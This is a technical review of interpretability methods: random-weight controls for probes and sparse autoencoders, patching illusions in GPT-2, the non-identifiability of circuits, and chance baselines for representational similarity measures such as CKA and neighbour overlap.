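If 7 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below the threshold, but only if the trained network beats all of them.

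In trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 100 copies with random weights. A random network still gives words like "awful" and "wonderful" their own activations, so a probe can probably classify many sentences correctly by detecting which words are present. This probe, on 1,000 sentences, doesn't provide evidence that BERT has learned anything more about sentiment, though it may have. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies in the test.

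In a third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations at its name. For the random network, they this time kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random ones, with a clear gap towards the end of the network, but most of what they found was already in the embeddings.

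The test can show different things depending on which weights are randomised. Keeping the embeddings fixed shows what the later layers add, while randomising everything shows whether training made any difference at all, including to the embeddings. The paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

### Where the trained networks differ

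There is also good evidence that SAEs find something in trained networks that is missing from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how closely each latent is tied to particular tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, then the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

is zero for a latent that is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

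Latents that are active on many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions are a sign of learning, but high entropy alone is not, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Heap and colleagues found such latents in trained Pythia-6.9B. In versions of the model with random weights, descriptions tended to be less accurate for latents that were active on more tokens. Averaging over all latents hides this difference.

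Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. They trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer, then shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained another SAE on the shuffled network. The second SAE also had many latents that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". But they could not make much sense of the rest, which activated on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or computer code. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores did separate trained from random networks in this case, which is consistent with their own results for the smallest Pythia models.

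Bricken and colleagues also looked at how latents affect the output. One latent in the trained model was active on DNA sequences and raised the probability of tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". When the researchers switched it off, the model predicted DNA less well. SAE training doesn't use the part of the network after the activations, so a sensible effect on the output can't come just from the SAE picking up a pattern in the text. In a random network, there is no reason why a latent for DNA should make DNA more likely. Fuzzing and detection don't use this evidence, because they test only what activates a latent.

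Chess gives a third example. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on language models that had read millions of chess or Othello games as lists of moves and had never seen a board. This gave them something close to an answer key, since anyone can work out from the moves which piece is on which square. One of their scores, coverage, takes each property g in a list G, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the latent i that detects it best:

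coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F₁(i, g)

F₁ is a standard measure that equals 1 only if the latent is active exactly when the property holds. Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess models than from ones with random weights.

Heap and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of language, but the scoring may matter as well. Whether there is still a knight on f3 depends on all the moves since it arrived, so a latent that responds to only one token can't get a perfect score. This scoring requires someone to list the properties beforehand, and nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which properties they thought to include.

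### What a new architecture would add

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on an architecture that nobody has tried before and gets an excellent score for its descriptions. Without testing networks of that architecture with random weights, the researcher can't tell how strongly the score supports learned structure. If nine in ten random networks would reach the same score, it can multiply the odds in favour of learned structure by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If only one in twenty would, it can multiply the odds by up to 20.

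The results for Pythia do not show how an untrained state space model would behave. There is also no single obvious way to randomise a network. In Pythia, random networks that kept the magnitude of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the network from before training did. A researcher who tried only the network from before training might have found a larger gap and attributed it to learning.

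Claims that different architectures share particular latents, such as those about transformers and Mamba, need two comparisons. One is the overlap between SAEs on untrained versions of both networks, which shows how much agreement the text and the method produce without any training of the networks. The other is the overlap between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network, which gives a realistic upper limit. If two SAEs on one transformer share only 30% of their latents, an overlap of 25% with Mamba would be impressive, provided the untrained networks overlapped much less. Researchers would have to measure all three overlaps the same way, for example by whether latents are active on the same texts, because directions in different networks can't be compared directly.

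These controls take little compute for probes but much more for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE, so a test with 20 random networks would take about ten days on that GPU for one layer of one architecture. Two or three random networks would be too few for a significance test but enough to reveal a case like Pythia-6.9B, where the scores for the trained and random networks were nearly the same.

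## Explanations that pass causal tests and still mislead

Probes and SAEs can score well on networks that have learned nothing, partly because they don't test whether the network uses what they find. Researchers usually address this by intervening on the activations and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test is stricter, but an explanation can pass it for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Trying the method on another architecture would probably not have revealed the problem in the best-studied cases, or in an earlier case that involved no intervention.

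### One neuron with several meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run many sentences through a network, take the ten that activate the neuron most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to questions about what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, it responded to historical events in sentences that began with a date. In the novels, it responded to characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

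Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been chosen by a neuron's activations or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions in activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

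Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences from a collection that lie farthest in almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, but the topic will differ in another collection. Some patterns did hold more widely. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency changed steadily with the neuron's activity in all four collections, a far higher share than chance would produce.

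Bolukbasi and colleagues found the mistake by changing the text they ran through a single network, and they left other models to future work. A new architecture probably would not have exposed it. Neuron 221 has no counterpart in another network, so a researcher could only have checked whether the other network's neurons also had coherent top sentences. They probably would in any network that places similar sentences near one another. Someone who used only the Quora questions could have tried several architectures and found clear patterns in all of them.

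### A patch that opens its own pathway

Ordinary activation patching replaces all the activations of some part of a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a finer version that changes them only along one direction. Let v be a direction of length one, and let p_A and p_B say how far the activations for inputs A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

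patched h_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

If the network then behaves as though B had A's value of some concept, it is natural to conclude that the direction v represents the concept. Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The unit h₂ can affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The signal travels through h₃.

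The misleading result needs only the first two dimensions. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) for an input of 1 and (5, 0) for an input of 5. The diagonal direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2), and the two points have projections 1/√2 and 5/√2 onto it. Patching the projection for input 5 into the run on input 1 therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2). This moves the pair from (1, 0) to (3, 2) and leaves h₃ at 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the diagonal stored the input.

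Patching h₁ alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching h₂ alone replaces a zero with a zero. Patching both units gives (5, 0) and leaves the output at 1. Patching along the diagonal changes the output only because it uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that never occurs on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. Each layer also contains a small MLP, and the one in layer 8 had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the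 position using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that has the desired effect when patched.

The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name. A negative figure means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name.

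| Makelov and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part of the direction, and that effect vanishes when one patches the whole layer. The MLP has many such directions because it compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. The rest of the network was still trained and used the position of the names, but the result required no learned structure in the MLP, where DAS seemed to find it.

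Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger GPT-2 model, where patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This helps explain why a method that edits facts by changing an MLP's weights also worked in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. They showed that in many middle layers, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction that relies on a large disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

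They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two parts of a network when those parts communicate through the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. Other architectures with wide layers and a path around them would probably have the same problem, so success on several of them would have been misleading. An architecture that forced all the information through the layer might have given a different result, but a researcher can make that comparison within GPT-2 by patching the residual stream, through which everything at a given token has to pass.

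### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make even a good explanation fail. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which can't affect the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the remainder alone brings the output only to 1.8, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

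This result depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales it. They write that rescaling makes the gap larger, but in this calculation it makes the gap smaller. With the rescaled vector, roughly (0, 0.89, 0.45), the output is exactly 5 and h₃ passes.

The test still fails in this example because the misleading diagonal also passes. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it. Removing the disconnected part of the diagonal therefore leaves the same direction as for h₃. In GPT-2, up to 768 of the MLP's dimensions can affect later layers, so the test is more likely to distinguish directions there.

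Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. In the experiment on facts, the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than return the other sentence's answer. The DAS direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half the preference without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a job, so one is important if patching it removes half the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

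In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the diagonal and h₃ in the tiny network is artificial, because one can rotate the axes so that the diagonal takes over the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, so calling the direction an illusion assumes that a network's components are meaningful units. They also concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this unlikely because the same thing would have to happen in almost every such layer.

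There is little disagreement about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found in the MLP changed the prediction as intended about 4% of the time, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Whatever we call the MLP direction, the result with random matrices is a good reason not to count it as something this layer learned.

### Maps that can match anything

DAS can also test a whole algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for a map that rearranges a layer's activations so that separate entries hold separate variables. The researcher then takes a variable's value from one input, inserts it into the run on another, and converts the result back into activations. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.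 When it is perfect, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

DAS allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any one-to-one function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps of values that real inputs can produce, provided that

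- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activations and compute whatever variables the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give, since such activations always exist. The map then performs computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

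The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but their experiments do. They first used a small MLP that decides whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. With linear maps, the proposed algorithms matched the trained network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest where in the network the computation happens. With flexible maps, two of the three algorithms matched almost perfectly at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. Even when the network's weights were random, the most flexible map produced a match of over 80%.

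They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps matched the proposed algorithm to all of them. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

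Flexible maps sometimes failed. In the MLP, they stayed near 50% for an algorithm that first copies one item and then computes the answer, apparently because they were still not flexible enough. More importantly, maps trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names, so testing on new inputs would have exposed at least some of the false matches.

Testing other architectures would have been much less useful. None of the theorem's conditions refers to a particular architecture, and flexible maps matched random versions of both architectures tested, MLPs and transformers. If a method succeeds about as often on random networks as on trained ones, even success on ten architectures barely changes the odds that it has found learned structure.

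### Many explanations for one small network

Even without very flexible maps, a single network can have many explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that qualifies once researchers have fixed what they want to explain and what counts as a valid explanation.

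To test this, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the intermediate steps might happen. They found 159 that passed every interchange test.

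A circuit they list in full, from a similar network, shows where some of these interpretations come from. In half of its 24 interpretations, one unit computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". The unit's activation is highest when no inputs are on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. The unit computes "not both" if the cutoff between true and false is set between one and two inputs, and "neither" if it is set between zero and one. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different accounts of how the network reaches its answer.

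As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

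These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, although they think someone would have to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The differences they count may not all matter, since any of the 24 interpretations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what the network will do.

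*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of the problem. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as when several probes fit the same activations equally well. The remedy is to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. If a researcher switches one off, another may take over, and the first will look unimportant. Restricting the form of the explanation doesn't help much here, because each pathway is sufficient. The remedy is more targeted interventions, such as switching off several pathways together.

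The choice between "not both" and "neither" looks more like underspecification, while the 85 circuits that each compute XOR alone look more like overdetermination.

When a network has many valid explanations, architectures are also more likely to agree by chance. In the network containing the circuit with 24 interpretations, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR fitted perfectly. If a random four of the 56 also fitted another architecture, the two networks would share at least one formula about 26% of the time, compared with about 2% if only one formula fitted each. A researcher who found one of the four in the first network and then looked only for that one in the second would have a 7% chance of finding it. Several attempts at the mapping or a more flexible method would raise that chance, and the match could look like evidence of a common algorithm.

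### What flexibility does to generality

A flexible method will tend to succeed on every architecture, so its generality may reflect its flexibility more than anything the networks have in common. A method that often fails is more informative when it succeeds. Arora and colleagues' patching could show a difference between a transformer and Mamba because it involved no map that they could adjust until the two models agreed.

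Limiting the maps to linear ones could make a method miss variables that a network stores in non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks, including recurrent ones, store some information this way. A failure on a new architecture might therefore only mean that the architecture stores the same information differently. A more flexible map might find the variable, but it might also seem to find one that the network doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose the right degree of flexibility.

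Linear maps can also mislead. They sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the Pythia model answered correctly, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear and had only one dimension. Researchers therefore need to restrict the maps and test them in other ways, for example on models with random weights, on new inputs, and with the disconnected part removed.

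Another approach compares networks without first choosing an explanation for either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit for a task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its parent than to those of the other model, allowing only linear transformations between them. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer to its parent only about half the time, which gives a score near one. The score is near zero when variants are always closer to their own parents.

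They tested this on 600 small transformers. Each was built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using one of six known algorithms. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the task with Mary and John, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while those within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although both consist of transformers.

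The method can therefore reveal a difference, which flexible maps rarely do. But a circuit is still needed to determine which parts of a real model to alter, and the enumeration of small networks suggests that the choice of circuit may not be unique. Two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The comparison also depends on the similarity measure used for the two sets of activations.

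## Measures of similarity between networks

The argument from generality assumes that different architectures learn something in common. Researchers can test this by running the same inputs through two networks and measuring how similar their activations are. The best-known results suggest that networks become more similar as they improve, even when one has learned from images and the other from text. In 2026, however, several teams found that part of this effect came from the similarity measures themselves, and they disagree about how to describe the rest.

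### Comparing arrangements instead of neurons

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. In a layer h = max(0, Wx + b), swapping rows 5 and 9 of W, along with the matching entries of b and the matching columns of the next layer's weights, leaves every output of the network the same, but neuron 5 now does what neuron 9 did. Nothing in training favours one order over another, so neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in a network trained from another seed.

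Where the next step is linear, there is even more freedom. For any rotation R,

W₂h = (W₂Rᵀ)(Rh)

so a network could store Rh instead of h, with every entry a mixture of the old ones, and produce the same result. This applies, for example, to a transformer's residual stream, if the weights that read from it and write to it change to match. Different architectures add a further problem, since one network may have 768 activations at a layer and the other 4,096.

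Researchers compare how two networks arrange a set of inputs. If one network gives similar activations to photographs of a beagle and a terrier, but very different ones to a photograph of a bridge, researchers can check whether the other network does the same, regardless of which neurons are involved. They run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

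A standard measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

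Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change CKA, which is appropriate if individual neurons have no fixed meaning. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. Two networks that both separate animals from buildings can therefore get a high similarity score even if they represent dog breeds differently.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. Let N_X(i) be the k inputs whose activations in the first network are closest to those for input i, and N_Y(i) the same for the second network. Then

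overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If the networks share three of ten neighbours for the average input, the overlap is 0.3. This measure does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order by distance, or how each network arranges the inputs outside the neighbourhood.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues make the strongest case that networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things; images and texts correspond to the shadows.

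The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using overlap with k = 10, and counted how many of 19 other visual tasks each model could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models varied more. The sample contained 17 vision transformers and 61 ResNets, which are convolutional networks, so the architectures differed substantially. But most of the ResNets were small, and many had learned from artificial images, so architecture, size and training data all varied together.

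The more surprising result came from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. All the models were transformers, so this comparison varied the kind of data much more than the architecture.

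Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way without losing any information. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those that did not. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches

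log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If two things each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, they occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were independent (0.005/0.0001), and the learner should treat them as very similar. These probabilities are properties of the events, so they are the same for photographs and descriptions, and a learner trained on either will arrive at the same similarities.

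Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data lose information. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar, as the theory suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

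According to the idealised argument, any network that reaches the optimum will have these similarities, whatever algorithm it uses to compute them.

### What unrelated networks score

Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing its null baseline, the score the measure gives when the networks have no real similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the baseline for CKA can be high and depends on the size of the networks.

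Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. They have nothing to do with each other. Each entry of XᵀY/(n − 1) is the sample covariance between a column of X and a column of Y. The true covariance is zero, but chance makes the sample value slightly positive or negative, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares can't cancel out, and there are d² of them, so

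average of ‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖² = d²/(n − 1)

Gröger and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that the baseline grows roughly as d/n. For normally distributed numbers, one can also work out the denominator. XᵀX/(n − 1) has d diagonal entries, whose squares average 1 + 2/(n − 1), and d(d − 1) other entries, whose squares average 1/(n − 1). Together they give

d(1 + 2/(n − 1)) + d(d − 1)/(n − 1) = d(n + d)/(n − 1)

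The result for Y is the same. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

CKA baseline ≈ d/(n + d)

With 1,000 samples, two unrelated representations of width 100 will score about 100/1,100, or 0.09. At width 1,000 they will score about 0.5.

Random vectors with many entries are nearly all at right angles to one another, so in a very wide network each input is similar only to itself. Two such networks have nearly identical similarity tables even if they have nothing of interest in common. Width also inflates CKA when there is a real relationship. Gröger and colleagues construct representations whose true CKA is below 1 and prove that, with a fixed number of samples, the measured value still approaches 1 as width grows.

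The baseline for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. If the representations are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in the second network are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the first network, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 10/999, or about 0.01.

| Width | CKA baseline, 1,000 samples | CKA baseline, 10,000 samples | Overlap baseline, k = 10, 1,000 samples |
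|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective width is smaller than the number of neurons and the baseline is lower than in the table. But larger models are usually wider, so their raw CKA scores can rise even if they have no more in common than small models do.

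Depth has a similar effect. Nobody knows beforehand which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. For M pairs whose chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, Gröger and colleagues show that

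expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. The limit rises slowly, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the number of really separate attempts. Still, when they simulated unrelated networks, the highest CKA score was clearly greater with 128 layers than with two. This affects any measure, including neighbour overlap, if researchers report only the best pair of layers.

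### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep X as it is, put the rows of Y in a random order so that each image is paired with some other image's caption, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles, they take a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. If s is 0.60 and τ is 0.52, the corrected score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A perfect score stays at 1. When the reported score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again, so that the threshold includes the benefit of searching.

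They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language model's ability. Unbiased CKA already corrects for some of the similarity that arises by chance, and Procrustes similarity measures how closely one representation fits the other after the best rotation.

| Gröger and colleagues | Before correction | After correction |
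|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remained almost unchanged, while the growth in overall similarity mostly disappeared, although all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours. They found no such convergence on exactly how close those neighbours are.

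This result also removes a possible suspicion that Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap because it gave the desired answer after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. Their reason was that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The baselines provide a separate reason to use neighbour overlap.

Unlike the randomised controls for SAEs and probes, which replace the trained weights, shuffling shows only whether two representations are related at all. They could be related because both networks received structured inputs. Gröger and colleagues tested random networks that received the same inputs, and the corrected CKA stayed at zero, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, with no topics or categories for the networks to pass on. Two untrained networks might agree somewhat on real photographs because both give similar activations to images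 with similar colours. Such baseline agreement would not obviously explain why better models agree more on the same photographs.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on how strongly they are related. The trend might therefore disappear under CKA because CKA depends on the strength of the relations, rather than because it is global.

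To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all n items without loops and always has n − 1 links. They built a tree from each model's activations and counted the share of links that the two trees have in common. Shuffling the items gives an expected share of 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items, so this baseline doesn't depend on width either.

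After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than unrelated models would, and the overlap generally grew with the models' capacity. This link overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that the relations between items are similar across networks at both the local and the global scale.

A minimum spanning tree partly reflects local structure, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the close match between the two measures therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. The tree also includes the links that join distant clusters, but a score that counts every link equally can be high even with little agreement on those links.

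To test agreement on distances, You and colleagues kept the shared links and neighbours but gave each a weight,

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, w is about 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and almost zero when τ = 0.01. The weighted scores kept 86% of the original neighbour overlap at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. The figures for the tree were 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

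Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter τ lowers the weight of any mismatch. The figures would fit distances that typically differ by about 10 to 20%, which could be called rough agreement. The trend with capacity also flattened as the test became stricter, which is better evidence against convergence on distances. At both scales, better models agreed more on which items are related, but any gain in agreement on how far apart they are was much less clear.

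### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local. In such a small collection, the nearest photograph to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle. Two models can then agree because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

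When k stayed at 10 and the collection grew to 15 million images and captions, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, which falls too, but the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When k was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap stayed stable. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections than mixed pairs did.

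Vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also compared how models rank the distances between images in ImageNet. Two families of vision models had a rank correlation of about 0.82. Six language models reading detailed captions ranked the distances within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the level among vision models. The weak agreement on distances therefore seems to occur mainly between vision and language models, and less between networks trained on the same kind of data.

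That matters for generality across architectures because a researcher who moves from a transformer to a state space model usually keeps the same kind of data. The high agreement among language models is encouraging, but most of these models are transformers, so it shows only that relations between texts stay similar across model families.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trend with ability continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models' agreement with vision models no longer rose with their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, although agreement between images and text remains well below agreement within either.

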